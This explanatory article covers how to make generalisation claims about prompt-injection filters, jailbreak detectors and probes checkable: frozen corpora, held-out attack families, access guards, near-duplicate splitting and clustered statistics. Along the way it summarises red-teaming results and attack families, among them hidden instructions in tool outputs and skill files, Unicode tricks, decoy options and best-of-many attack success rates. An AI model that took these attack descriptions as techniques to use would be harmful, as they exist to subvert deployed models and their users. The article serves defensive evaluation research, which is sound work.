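# Checkable generalisation claims in AI safety evaluation: tagged corpora, frozen test splits and guarded test access

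## What is a generalisation claim, and why can a reader not check it from the paper alone?

A generalisation claim in AI safety evaluation is a statement that a defence's measured result also holds for examples, kinds of attack or settings that the builders did not use when developing the defence. Authors make such claims about defences such as jailbreak detectors, injection filters and probes. Jailbreak detectors try to spot prompts that get a language model to break its safety rules. Injection filters look for instructions that an outsider has hidden in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. Probes are small classifiers that work on a model's internal activations.

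An evaluation starts from a corpus, a collection of attacks and benign (harmless) examples. Researchers divide it into a development split, which they can study freely while they design and tune the defence, and a test split, which they set aside to judge the finished product. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), a preprint on malicious instructions in the "skill" files that extend AI agents, collected 700 skills, used 560 to write rules and choose settings, and then scored the other 140 with the settings fixed. It also kept identical files in the same split so that the test would not include files already used in development.

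The test produces two numbers. The detection rate (also "recall" or "true-positive rate") is the share of attacks that the defence flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign examples that it flags by mistake. Neither means much alone, because a filter that flags everything detects 100% of attacks. Most detectors produce a score and flag whatever lies above a threshold, so their builders can lower the threshold to catch more attacks, but this also causes more false alarms. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026), a preprint, compares fifteen released injection detectors. One of them, PIGuard, gave the message "Password updated." a score of 1.00, the most suspicious score possible. At its default threshold, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the benign tool outputs in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks. These false alarms would have stopped about 60% of the tasks.

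### New examples, new families, new domains

"It works on unseen attacks" can mean at least three things, and they differ a lot in strength.

The weakest generalisation claim is that the defence works on new examples of attacks it already knows. Sometimes the new examples differ little from the old ones. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a preprint on jailbreak detectors, draws on a public collection in which all the prompts of one type shared the same underlying request and differed mainly in the string of characters added at the end. The preprint rebuilds that set with 850 different requests. Even when the examples vary, a detector can score well by recognising their source. In the workshop paper *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) pooled 18 datasets and trained probes on them. On held-out examples from the same sources, one probe reached an AUC of 0.997. AUC is the probability that a detector scores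 a random attack above a random benign text, so guessing gives 0.5. Fomin then left out one whole dataset at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the missing one, and the AUC fell to 0.912. The likely reason is that several of the datasets contain only attacks and several others only benign text, so a probe can classify those texts correctly just by recognising where they came from.

A stronger claim is that the defence works on new attack families, meaning groups of attacks that share a technique. The twelve families in *Beyond AUROC* include translation into Zulu, persuasive rewording, and splitting a forbidden request into innocent-looking parts. The usual test is to hide one family during training, score the defence on it, and repeat for each family. Results vary widely. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports 99.98% mean detection over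 four hidden families with no false positives. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) tuned only the threshold on the remaining families. Its detector's average F1 (a score from 0 to 1 that combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct) was between 0.45 and 0.49 at the standard setting, level with the best simple baseline or slightly below it. The table in that preprint uses a more sensitive setting that favours the detector, and a reader knows this only because the preprint discloses it.

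The novelty of a "new family" also depends on how the families were defined. Three of the twelve families in *Beyond AUROC* use the same persuasion technique, with a different model writing the text for each. If a detector were trained on two of them and tested on the third, the third would count as a new family even though only the writing model had changed.

The strongest claim is that the defence works in new domains or languages. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) tests this separately from the weaker claims, with one test split from the same pool as the training data and three test sets from outside it. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) also adds separately sourced domain-shift sets to its ordinary test split. Detection rates can fall sharply outside the training data. With the threshold set to allow 1% false positives, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, a benchmark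 of emails, tables and code, but 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Liu found 1,116 full BIPIA inputs in PIGuard's published training data.

The evidence for languages is more indirect. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, showed AI shopping agents misleading product claims in ten languages. The attack worked every time in German, Spanish and Japanese, in 80.6% of trials in English and in 44.4% in Russian. These figures measure an attack's success against a model, not a detector's performance, but they are a decent reason not to assume that an English figure carries over to other languages.

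The ranking is rough, since a detector might handle a new language but fail on a new trick in English. Still, a reader should know which of these claims a paper is making, and the phrase "generalises to unseen attacks" often doesn't specify that.

### One result, three histories

In an invented example, a research group has a corpus of 800 attacks, in eight families of 100 each, along with some benign text. The group uses five families (500 attacks) for development and the other three (300 attacks) for the test. It writes in its paper that "our detector catches 85% of attacks from families it never saw", and includes a table in which the detector flags 255 of the 300. This is the middle claim, about new families.

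The group may have finished the detector, run it once on the three test families, counted 255 and written the paper.

Suppose a detector catches 180 of 300 test attacks, or 60%, on its first run. Its developers read the 120 it missed, notice that many use the same few phrases, add a rule and lower the detection threshold. On the next run, the detector catches 255 of the same 300. It is still true, in a narrow sense, that the detector "never saw" the test attacks, because none entered the training data, but its developers had read 120 of them before the second run.

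In a third case, the group originally collected eleven families and built the detector on five. It then tested the detector on 100 attacks from each of the other six, and the detector caught 92, 85, 78, 55, 40 and 30. The group decided that the last three families were "low quality" and left them out. That left a corpus of eight families and a test result of 255 out of 300, or 85%. Over all six test families, the detector had caught 380 out of 600, or about 63%.

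In the second history the group adjusted the defence to the test attacks, and in the third it chose the test attacks to suit the defence. The published table is identical in all three histories.

Releasing the code and data does not fix this. Anyone who runs them will get 255 out of 300 whichever history is true, because the files contain the final detector and the test data but not the steps that led to the result. Rerunning them therefore confirms only the arithmetic. The reader wants to know how the detector would do on an attack family that nobody in the group has seen, and that depends on the history. In the third history, about 63% is a better guess than 85%. In the second, it's hard to say. If the added rule captures something general, 85% might hold up, but if it matches a few phrasings from those 300 attacks, the true figure may be nearer the original 60%.

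None of this needs a dishonest author. People open test files to debug a crash, and some attack families really are low quality.

Test attacks that suit the defence also occur in real evaluations. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026), a single-author preprint on an open-source injection detector, describes a benchmark of 80 documents, 30 of them containing attacks. Munirathinam built it knowing what two of the detector's components measure. Adding either component to the existing pattern-matching rules gave a perfect F1 of 1.000. Munirathinam flagged the risk that the attacks suited the detector, and later built a second set of 50 documents that played no part in the design, 30 of them containing reworded attacks. On this set, the component that looks for sudden changes in writing style scored 0.000 by itself. Its threshold was based on attacks in capital letters, but the new attacks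 matched the tone of the surrounding text.

The drop from 1.000 to 0.000 somewhat overstates the damage, since the perfect score came with the pattern-matching rules also running. It is fairer to compare the combined system on both sets. Its score fell from 1.000 on the first to 0.815 on the second, where it caught 22 of the 30 attacks. That is still a large fall, and a reader could not have predicted it from the first benchmark alone.

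### An audit from the inside

The other failure, fitting a defence to the data later used to test it, is harder to document because the evidence lies in what people did months earlier. The most detailed 2026 example is *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, in which Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audit their own system, CASCADE. CASCADE is a defence for applications that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard through which AI applications find and call outside tools. The model reads each tool's description and output, and an attacker can hide instructions in either. CASCADE applies a set of rules to incoming text, then compares the text with a stock of reference texts, and can use a small local language model as a further check. It allows the text, blocks it or refers it to a person.

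The run is thoroughly documented. It used code fixed at one Git commit (a recorded state of a code repository) and a corpus identified by its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the file changes. The published results include the decision on all 5,000 records, of which 3,479 were malicious and 1,521 benign. Without the second opinion, the system flagged 94.77% of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 11.70%, counting a referral to a person as a flag.

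But there was no held-out partition. The authors had developed CASCADE on the same 5,000 records. When they tried to establish how they had arrived at the thresholds, the development record contradicted itself:

- For an earlier pair of values, one account describes a search over the full corpus for the best trade-off between detection and false positives.
- For the values in the evaluated run, the code carries two accounts. One describes an optimisation on 500 records from the same corpus, the other a redistribution of weights.

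According to all the accounts, no outside data came in. The authors therefore conclude that every figure in their paper is a "development-corpus measurement" and that none is an estimate of performance on held-out data.

Nobody can say exactly how much that inflates the result, but the audit gives some hints. Of the 561 distinct reference texts that CASCADE uses for comparison, 412 also appear word for word in the corpus. Among attacks without a template around them, the system caught 92.41% of those that also appear among the reference texts and 83.18% of the rest. The audit calls this an association, since the two groups may differ in other ways.

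Inflation from the overlap is also easy to miss. Simply deleting the shared records raises overall detection slightly, to 94.94%, because those records were mostly of the harder kind. An earlier version of the same preprint concluded that the overlap did not inflate the figures, and its readers had no particular reason to doubt that.

The corpus also inflated the system's scores. About two thirds of the records are texts placed inside one of five fixed templates, four used only for attacks and one only for benign text. A rule that just checks for the four attack templates catches 72.84% of all attacks with no false positives. On the 1,255 distinct texts without a template, CASCADE detects 85.84% of attacks and wrongly flags 21.13% of benign texts, and even those texts were available during development.

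This is one system in one unreviewed preprint, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. I think it matters because the developers themselves could not reconstruct how they had set two numbers, even with the code, the corpus, the logs and their own memories. A reader who has only the paper has no way to do it. The commit and the hash don't help, because they establish what ran in August 2026, not what the developers had looked at before then.

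Some authors legitimately avoid the difficulty by claiming less. Louck and colleagues publish their attack scenarios with the labels attached, and they describe a score on them as "a regression check rather than a generalization claim". Authors who want to make a generalisation claim need to leave evidence of the order of events.

### Three practices

Three practices produce such evidence:

- **Tag the corpus first.** The authors commit the attack corpus to a repository and attach a version tag, a name that points to that one commit, before anyone writes defence code, which addresses the doubt that they chose the attacks to suit the defence.
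- **Freeze the test split.** They fix exactly which examples are held out, byte for byte, so that an outsider can detect it if they later drop a hard family or move it into development, which addresses the doubt that they reshaped the test once they knew the results.
- **Guard access to it.** They block or record every use of the test split until the defence is final, with anything from a line of code to an outside custodian, which addresses the doubt that they adjusted the defence to the test attacks.

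Test access still needs a guard when there is a written plan. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), a preprint on probes that stay fixed while the model beneath them changes, registered one of its defences in advance. Before the registered run, a check on a workstation read that defence's scores on all 30 attacked cases and printed how many stood out. The researchers had planned to count successes over nine of those cases, and they settled on eight after the preview. The paper discloses all of this, reports both figures, and states that no threshold or decision rule was changed. The results would have looked the same without that disclosure.

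## Which order of events rules out which kind of tuning?

The three practices work by fixing an order among four events:

- **C**: the authors freeze the corpus, including the list of examples that belong to the test split.
- **D**: they begin work on the defence.
- **F**: they freeze the defence, with its thresholds and the rules for scoring it.
- **O**: they open the test split for the first time. From then on, test data or scores computed from them have reached the people or programs building the defence.

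D always comes before F. Otherwise the events can come in almost any order, and a reader mainly needs to know whether C came before D and whether F came before O.

### Two separate guarantees

If C comes before D, the authors can't have picked test attacks by looking at which ones their detector catches, because the detector didn't exist yet. They also can't quietly drop a hard family later. Munirathinam's first benchmark lacked this protection because its author already knew what the detector's components measure when writing the documents.

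C before D shows that nobody fitted the test to the defence's behaviour, but someone could still have fitted it to the plan for the defence. People usually have a defence in mind before they write any code, and someone who plans to build a filter for capital letters can collect attacks in capital letters on the first day.

F before O rules out the opposite adjustment, because a rule that the developers added on Monday can't be a response to test errors they first saw on Tuesday. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026), a preprint on defences against encoded jailbreaks of models that accept images, computed its held-out results once and compared them with its development results. Only two of the 32 comparisons differed at the usual level of statistical significance, and neither remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The preprint claims only that its results were not fitted to its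 own evaluation set, which is the most that F before O can support. It leaves open whether the results would hold on another benchmark.

This order also tends to leave some failures in the record. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, a study of how language models write wrong signs in mathematics, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) froze their pass criteria in Git before scoring any held-out case. Their results passed 23 of 29 checks, and they reported the six failures.

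F has to cover the scoring rules as well as the code. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* settled on eight cases instead of nine after a preview. The defence had fired on every case in both sets, so the choice made no difference to that preview, but it could have. A frozen rule can still be a bad one. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a preprint on knowledge conflicts in language models, fixed its system, data, scorer and hypotheses by hash before its first external test, then found that its rule for matching answers was too lenient and stopped using the numbers as evidence.

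Keeping a test set unopened doesn't guarantee that its makeup is independent of development results, nor does the second guarantee the first. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) sealed its test set on 21 September 2026, before running any model on it, and left out the 93 tasks that models had already seen in development. But development had begun by then, and its results influenced the choice of sources and the number of tasks taken from each.

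The reverse happened in *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* (2026), a preprint on text classifiers written by a language model. Its authors scored version 7 on their held-out datasets, then designed version 8 using some text templates they had written after seeing those scores. The datasets were still held out from training, but they were no longer unseen for version 8. Readers can tell because the preprint lists every such decision.

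Hashes alone provide neither guarantee, as the CASCADE audit by Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş showed.

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a preprint on a filter for injections and jailbreaks, reports both orders. Its developers reserved a set of 156 Russian dialogues before development, ran the frozen release on it once and changed nothing afterwards. The filter missed 9.0% of the attacks. Even with the right order, the test is limited because every request in the set is an attack. It can't give a false-positive rate for requests, and a filter that blocked everything would have scored better.

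Freezing the corpus first also means that the test attacks exist the whole time the builders work on the defence, often on their own machines, where anyone can open them by accident or out of curiosity. A corpus frozen first therefore needs an access guard. The need is even clearer when a program does the building. *TowerBridge* (2026) has an AI agent edit an image-and-text model, and because the test sets are public, it ensures that none of the agent's tools can read them. If human builders wrote the attacks themselves, a guard can hide the scores from them, but they will still remember what they wrote.

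### The possible orders

The table applies the scheme to the invented group with 800 attacks and its published result of 255 out of 300.

| Order | Error still possible | Evidence a reader needs | In the 800-attack example |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, D, F, O | Attacks chosen to suit a planned defence | Dates for the corpus, the first defence code and the final defence, and a record showing no earlier opening | The group fixes the corpus, builds the detector and runs it once: 255 of 300 |
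| C, D, O, F | Defence adjusted to the test attacks | A record of every opening, with the score at the first | 180 of 300 on the first run, 255 after the developers read the 120 misses |
| D, C, F, O | Attacks chosen to suit a half-built defence | The state of the defence at C, the reasons for including each family, and a record showing no opening before F | The group collects its test families after it has started on the detector, then runs it once |
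| D, F, C, O | Attacks written to suit the finished defence | A date for the final defence, the rule for making the test, and an account of every test set made | The group freezes the detector, then writes three new families |
| D, F, O, C | Attacks dropped because the defence missed them | Scores on everything the group ever tested | 380 of 600 becomes 255 of 300 when the group drops three families |
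| D, O, C, F | Both kinds of adjustment | All of the scores and a record of every opening | The group reads its misses, adds a rule, then drops the weakest families |

If the builders see the test data before they start work, the effect is the same as in C, D, O, F.

Readers have to rely on the dates and the access record to tell which row applies. Authors can set the dates in their own files, so the dates need support from outside the group, such as an external timestamp.

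### Tests made after the freeze

In the order D, F, C, O, researchers finish the defence before they make the test. *HydroJEV* (Mu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this order for a tool unrelated to language-model attacks. When an alarm goes off in a water distribution network, the tool classifies the cause as a cyberattack, a physical fault, unusual but normal operation or a broken sensor. It relies on Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each cause in about a second. Each test example is a six-hour "window" of simulated readings, so the researchers could generate new ones at any time.

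The researchers worked in six rounds. In each, they froze the hypotheses, the analysis code and the question put to Jev, and recorded hashes of the code and the question. They generated the test windows only after that, usually 200 per set. A script analysed each set once and would not overwrite its output. Once a round had used a set, later rounds could use it only as development data.

The fresh sets changed the paper's conclusions about two designs, both of which the older sets had favoured. One design accepted every harmless verdict from Jev and left the other cases to a hand-written set of rules. On the four sets used to design and check it, this combination beat the rules alone by 0.047 and Jev alone by 0.049 in macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over the four causes. On two sets generated after the freeze, the differences were −0.001 and −0.035, and the paper does not claim that Jev improves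 on the rules. A stricter design accepted a harmless verdict only when the rules agreed, and otherwise asked a large language model. On the fresh sets, it stayed level with the language model's own accuracy and handled 35–38% of the cases without calling that model.

A newly generated test set can still repeat development data or cover only known mechanisms. In the first round, overlapping random seeds made three of 40 test windows identical to development windows, which Mu and colleagues disclose as a slight bias in their favour. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026), a preprint on diagnosing failures in AI agents, generated 216 test records from a new seed and froze them before running any model, but it used the same generator as before. It therefore makes only the weakest kind of generalisation claim, that the result holds for new samples of known mechanisms.

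The order also can't show that the test was fair. Mu and colleagues wrote the unseen event types themselves. One of these families doesn't seem to favour the tool, since they built it from events that mimic other causes, and only 58% of accepted verdicts on it were correct, compared with 84% on familiar events. Their sampling rule is more of a concern. On the two networks they transferred the tool to, they redrew any event that set off none of the checks in the tool's evidence. On the smaller network, they had to simulate 161 pipe bursts to get 50 that qualified. The rule makes sense for a tool that starts work only after an alarm, but the result doesn't cover the other 111 bursts.

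### A model that did not exist yet

The test examples can also be old, provided something else in the experiment is new. *Wrong Design Intent Is Worse Than Never Conditioning* (2026), a preprint on computer-aided design programs, froze one analysis on 7 July 2026 and ran the evaluations for that analysis on 8 July, so the results didn't exist at the time of the freeze.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, go further by having researchers wait for a new model. P-hacking means trying one analysis after another until a result looks significant, and a researcher who labels data with a language model can do it by changing the prompt or settings. Under the paper's protocol, the researcher registers the whole procedure and a rule for which future models qualify, then runs the procedure on the first qualifying model released.

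They tested the idea on two tasks in which there was nothing to find. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were AI-written, and labelling 3% or more of them as AI counted as a successful hack. In the other, models judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, for 100 pairs of days. Models should have picked the later day half the time, and picking it 53% of the time or more counted as a hack. They ran 11 configurations of prompts and settings on 14 existing models, registered their plan on 25 March 2026, and then ran it on six later models.

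Across all 20 models, 17 of 23 hacks (74%) on the review task failed on the next model, as did 32 of 44 (73%) on the diet task. On Grok 4.20, the first qualifying model after the registration, six of seven hacks failed.

Researchers can't tune a prompt against a model that doesn't exist yet, because tuning requires running the model, reading its output and changing the prompt. They can still tune against its predecessors, and some of that tuning carries over because models resemble each other. The protection also depends on committing to a task and configuration before running the new model. The preprint's table shows that five of the 22 combinations of task and configuration crossed the threshold on Grok 4.20, so a researcher who had waited for that model and then searched the combinations would have found a false result.

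The 73% failure rate is not far above what chance would produce. A fair coin tossed 100 times gives 53 or more heads about 31% of the time, so if the diet hacks were pure luck, roughly 69% would have failed on the next model. The comparison isn't exact, because all the models saw the same 100 pairs. The six-of-seven result also starts from hacks on GPT 5.4, which wasn't on the registered list of earlier models. This doesn't seem to have inflated the result, since the table shows five hacks when counting starts from GPT 5.3 Chat, the next most recent model, and all five failed on Grok 4.20.

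The claim that the model did not exist at registration also needs checking. OpenRouter, the service through which the authors ran their models, gives 31 March as the release date on its *grok 4.20 beta* page. A third-party listing, Design for Online's *xAI*, dates a beta version to 12 March, before the registration. The listing is a weak source, and there is no sign that the authors used that beta. But if its date is right, the claim can only be that they did not tune against this model, rather than that they could not have.

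### Which design gives the better evidence?

A fresh test protects against tuning better than a frozen one. Nobody can leak or look at attacks that haven't been written yet, so a reader only needs proof that the defence was final before the test existed and doesn't have to trust months of access records. Fresh tests can also be replaced after use if a generator can produce more. By contrast, *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026), a preprint on a data-analysis agent, ran each system once on a fixed test split of 80 tasks and then declared the split "spent", so it left a difference unresolved.

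Freezing the corpus before building the defence gives better protection against a tailored test. People who write attacks after finishing a defence know exactly what it catches. They could also write several sets of attacks and publish only the one that gives the defence its best score, and the hash of the defence would be the same. If they write the corpus first, they know much less about what the defence will catch, but the reader has to trust that the guard kept the test split out of its development.

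A group can combine the two. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), a preprint on training a small coding model, uses a hash of task-family names to reserve whole families for its exam before any attempt. It also records a random seed that later runs can't change. A safety group could freeze its attack families and the recipe for generating examples before D, then generate the test attacks after F from a seed that nobody in the group chose. The builders would still know the families in advance, so this suits a claim about new examples better than one about new families. For new families, it is probably better to have outsiders write the attacks after F, without access to the defence, and to report every family they write.

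## How should the test split be drawn so that passing it means something?

A group can freeze its test split before writing any defence code, keep it locked until the defence is final, and still learn nothing about whether its detector generalises to new attacks. Suppose the group writes one attack, has a script produce 1,000 small variations, and puts 200 of them in the test split. Passing the test will show only that the detector recognises an attack its builders already had 800 versions of.

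The meaning of a good score depends on which rows (single labelled examples) the authors keep together when they split the corpus. There are five common choices.

| What stays together | Claim that a good score supports | What can still flatter the score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; each row goes to either split at random | The defence works on more examples from the same pool | Copies and rewordings in both splits |
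| Clusters of near-duplicates | It works on examples that aren't close copies of development data | The same technique, template or source in both splits |
| Attack families | It works on techniques missing from the development data | Families that are close relatives |
| All attacks by one generating model | It works on attacks that another model writes | The same techniques and scenarios |
| Domains, such as a language or an application | It works in a setting missing from the development data | The same attacks in a new setting |

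Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, compute a small change to a model's weights that restores refusals lost in fine-tuning. They split each of 15 public benchmarks by row with a stratified shuffle, then use about 60% of the prompts to compute the change and report results on the other 40%. Both parts have roughly the same mix of prompts, so the split suits a claim about further prompts from those benchmarks but can't support one about new kinds of prompt.

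### Finding near-duplicates

A random split often puts two versions of one text on opposite sides. The usual check for this has five steps:

1. Convert every text to lower case and remove extra spaces.
2. Cut each text into overlapping runs of words. With runs of three, known as word 3-grams, "please send the report today" becomes "please send the", "send the report" and "the report today".
3. For each pair of texts, divide the number of runs they share by the number of distinct runs in the two together. This ratio, the Jaccard resemblance, is 0 for texts with no run in common and 1 for texts with exactly the same runs.
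4. Link every pair whose resemblance reaches a chosen threshold.
5. Treat linked texts as one cluster, including texts linked only through a third, and assign the whole cluster to one split.

The settings matter a lot. If two ten-word sentences differ only in their eighth word, they share five of their eleven distinct 3-grams, a resemblance of 0.45. A threshold of 0.5 would allow them to be put in different splits.

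Rashid, Hira and Rath (2026), in *Real Package, Wrong Controller*, study scripts for industrial controllers, some written by language models and some by people. To find near-duplicates, they compare runs of five tokens and use a resemblance threshold of 0.90. After dropping 55 exact copies, they found 12 near-duplicates among the remaining 1,018 files. The threshold is strict, so the check finds scripts that are almost identical but misses looser matches. In a script of 100 tokens with no repeated runs, changing one token in the middle gives a resemblance of 0.90, and a second change elsewhere lowers it to 0.81.

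*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* uses a weaker splitting method in its first phase, dropping exact duplicates and shuffling the rest, and a stronger one in its second, keeping each near-duplicate cluster within a single split. The researchers then checked the frozen files by item identifier and text hash. These checks missed eight pairs across the splits that differed only in capitals or spacing, which a text hash can't match. Three of those pairs had one item in the probe's training data and the other in its evaluation data. Eight pairs among thousands of prompts are unlikely to have changed the results.

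Test data can also leak in through the model being probed. Before fine-tuning a language model on public datasets for one experiment, the same researchers removed 7,598 training examples from one dataset and 2,243 from another because the prompts appeared word for word in their frozen splits. They checked only the prompt field, so they missed evaluation items in later turns of some conversations in the first dataset.

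Similarity checks also miss texts that have the same origin but little wording in common. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026), a preprint from outside AI safety, describes an attempt to build a classifier that sorts patients' messages in Kinyarwanda by urgency. The corpus contains the same symptoms in the first person ("I have") and the third person ("she has"), and the two versions overlap too little for a similarity rule to link them. It's safer to record which sentence, template or request each row came from, and to keep rows with the same origin in the same split.

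### A bad split, faithfully frozen

The Bayizere project's first corpus contained a million rows, which a program had generated from 184 phrases in four languages. One of its two evaluation splits, a "family holdout", was meant to keep some phrases out of training, but every row in it used a phrase that also appeared in training.

The frozen manifest, a file describing the dataset's contents, had included that figure since the first commit of the data pipeline, but nobody read it. People did read two other fields, and both were correctly zero.

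Freezing this split did not improve it. Anyone who checked the files against their hashes would have found them unchanged and the overlap still there. Freezing keeps a split the same whether it is good or bad, and it may even make a bad one look more trustworthy. Bayizere reports a similar case in which an incomplete archive passed its checksum.

A program should check for overlap between the splits before the test split is frozen. Once every row has a label for its origin, the program only has to list the origins in each split and stop if a label appears in both lists. Authors can publish the result beside the hash to show readers that the test split is unchanged and that the splits had no origins in common when it was frozen.

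### Holding out whole families

*Antares-Smaug* (Khan and P, preprint, November 2026) gives an example of a fuller protocol. It describes attacks on Laya, an open model that reads a text and assigns a probability to each of several named options. Software might use Laya to choose which department handles a support ticket, and the ticket's writer could try to make it choose the wrong one.

The corpus consists of 566 synthetic items and 81 scripted ways of editing them, which the preprint calls conditions. Every model receives exactly the same edited texts. The conditions fall into three groups:

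- **Build families.** Eighteen conditions in four families were available for designing defences: injected commands, leaked labels, character noise such as typos, and floods of irrelevant text.
- **Held-out families.** Another 49 conditions in nine families were off limits. They include newly worded commands, imitation chat formatting, false claims of authority, decoy options, disguised commands and Unicode tricks, which use invisible or look-alike characters.
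- **Controls.** The last 14 conditions test which ingredient makes an attack work.

Khan and P wrote all the families before running anything. They then used only the build families to write a sanitiser, a program that cleans the text before Laya reads it. They hashed its source code before producing any held-out result and did not change it afterwards, although no external timestamp confirms when they hashed it.

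They also wrote a second sanitiser before any results existed, this time with the list of held-out families in mind. They label it "informed" and don't present its scores as held-out results. The table gives attack success against a version of Laya they had already fine-tuned, counting only items the model gets right without an attack.

| Attack families | No sanitiser | Frozen sanitiser | Informed sanitiser |
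|---|---|---|---|
| Injected commands and leaked labels (build) | 22.9% | 6.5% | 10.9% |
| Character noise and neutral floods (build) | 17.5% | 12.0% | 15.7% |
| New sentence attacks (held out) | 36.8% | 27.0% | 15.5% |
| Unicode tricks (held out) | 34.9% | 23.7% | 1.5% |
| Disguised commands (held out) | 15.5% | 11.3% | 15.5% |
| Edited option descriptions and decoy options (held out) | 6.1% | 6.8% | 6.8% |
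| Label-filled and neutral floods (held out) | 21.6% | 21.4% | 26.6% |

The frozen sanitiser cut attacks from the two build families in the table's first row by 72%, attacks from the other two build families by about 31%, and held-out sentence attacks by 27%. On Laya as originally released, it cut attacks from the first-row families by 82% and held-out sentence attacks by 26%. A paper that tested the sanitiser only on the injected commands and leaked labels it was written for would have made it look much more effective than it was on other attacks.

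The informed sanitiser stopped nearly all the Unicode tricks, and knowing the held-out families seems to have helped. Its broader cleaning rules may also explain some of its advantage over the other sanitiser, so the gap between the two doesn't measure exactly how much that knowledge helped.

Fine-tuning held up better on new sentences. Khan and P trained Laya on 2,818 ordinary rows plus 761 extra rows. In the control model's training data the extra rows were plain copies, and in the defended model's the same rows carried attacks from all four build families. Held-out sentence attacks succeeded 33.4% of the time against the control and 3.4% against the defended model. In the abstract, the success rate for "character edits" fell only from 25% to 20%, but this average includes floods of neutral text. The rate for Unicode tricks alone fell by 3.0 points, from about 35%.

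The held-out sentence attacks may not have been new to the fine-tuned model. Training on injected commands alone cut them by 30.0 points, as much as training on all four build families. Khan and P had predicted that training on one family would do little against the others, and they report that the prediction failed. They attribute this to a form the attacks share, a sentence in the text that names an option. The fine-tuned model seems to have learned that form. The frozen sanitiser matches particular phrases, so most of the same attacks were new to it. How new a family is therefore depends on the defence as well as the attack, and a reader should ask what the held-out families have in common with the build families.

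A low average success rate can also understate the risk from an attacker who can try several texts. Khan and P calculated how often attacks would succeed if an attacker could try 34 held-out attack texts on each item and keep whichever worked best. Success rose from 18.3% for an average text to 84.2% against the frozen sanitiser, and from 5% to 58% against the fine-tuned model.

The main weakness of the protocol is that the same two people wrote the attacks and the defences. They acknowledge that they knew the attack families held out from the defence, and that families written by someone else would give different numbers. The items and labels are also synthetic, and each defended model comes from a single training run.

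### Rotating what is left out

A group with few families can take turns leaving each one out. Dingeto and Leeney (2026), in *AgentRedBench*, do this for a guard that checks what services such as Gmail and Salesforce send back to an AI agent. Both work for StackOne, a software vendor. Their three main attack types plant a link in the agent's reply, change the recipient of a message, or change its contents. They trained three versions of the guard, each without one type, and tested each version on the type it had missed:

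- Planted links: 127 of 146 caught, or 87.0%.
- Changed contents: 156 of 176, or 88.6%.
- Changed recipients: 276 of 338, or 81.7%.

Dingeto and Leeney also held out domains and generating models. The main guard caught 99.2% of 133 attacks that came through four services absent from its training data. Two Claude models wrote its training attacks, and it caught 85.5% of new attacks written by GPT-5.4-mini and 90.0% of those written by Gemini 3 Flash. If the researchers had held out only the services, they could have claimed near-perfect generalisation from an accurate figure.

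The rotation tests the training method rather than the guard the company released, which was trained on all three types. The builders also knew all three types when they designed the guard. The types share wording, such as official-looking audit notices, which probably makes a missing type easier to recognise. The results for the three versions do not include false-positive rates.

A new domain can be harder or easier than the development domains. In *Antares-Smaug*, sentence attacks on the fine-tuned model succeeded 30.4% of the time on the development domains, 52.0% on texts in other languages and 12.7% on a new set of options. Khan and P also set several warning signals to go off on 5% of clean development items, but the same thresholds gave false alarms on 8% to 18% of clean items in the new domains.

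### Shortcuts that survive every split

Holding out groups of attacks doesn't help if all attacks differ from all benign examples in some irrelevant way. Rashid and colleagues trained a classifier to tell machine-written scripts from human ones. They held out attack techniques, then generating models, then equipment vendors, and the classifier got a perfect score of 1.000 each time. One reason was that 95.2% of the human files ended with a line break and none of the machine-written ones did, so leaving out any one model or technique didn't remove this difference. The classifier still worked after they stripped out the formatting, so there were other giveaways. They conclude that it had learned where the files came from, which is weak evidence of who wrote them.

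Dingeto and Leeney found a similar fault in one version of their guard. This version read the user's request along with the service's response, and it scored 100% on held-out attacks with no false positives. But when they paired harmless responses with requests from the attack scenarios, the guard flagged 80% of the responses. It had learned to recognise which collection a request came from, and no split of those collections would have revealed that.

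Researchers can check for such shortcuts by training a classifier on formatting alone, or by swapping parts between attacks and benign examples as Dingeto and Leeney did. If either test gives a high score, they need to repair the corpus before splitting it.

### How much do 300 attacks tell?

The invented research group tested its detector on 300 attacks, 100 from each of three families, and the detector caught 255 (85%). If the 300 outcomes were independent, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points.

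They aren't independent. Attacks in one family share a technique, so a detector that catches one is more likely to catch the next. The within-family correlation, ρ, measures this. It is 0 if the outcome for one attack tells nothing about others in its family, and 1 if the detector always catches either the whole family or none of it. Statisticians express the resulting loss of information as a design effect. For families of equal size, with *m* attacks in each, it is:

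design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

With 100 attacks per family and a correlation of 0.1, this gives 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9. Dividing 300 by 10.9 gives about 28, so the 300 attacks carry as much information as 28 independent ones. The margin of error grows from 4 points to about 13.

Writing more attacks in the same three families barely helps. With 1,000 per family, the 3,000 attacks are still equivalent to fewer than 30 independent ones. It helps a great deal to add families instead. If 300 attacks are spread over 30 families of ten, the design effect is 1.9 and they are equivalent to about 158 independent attacks.

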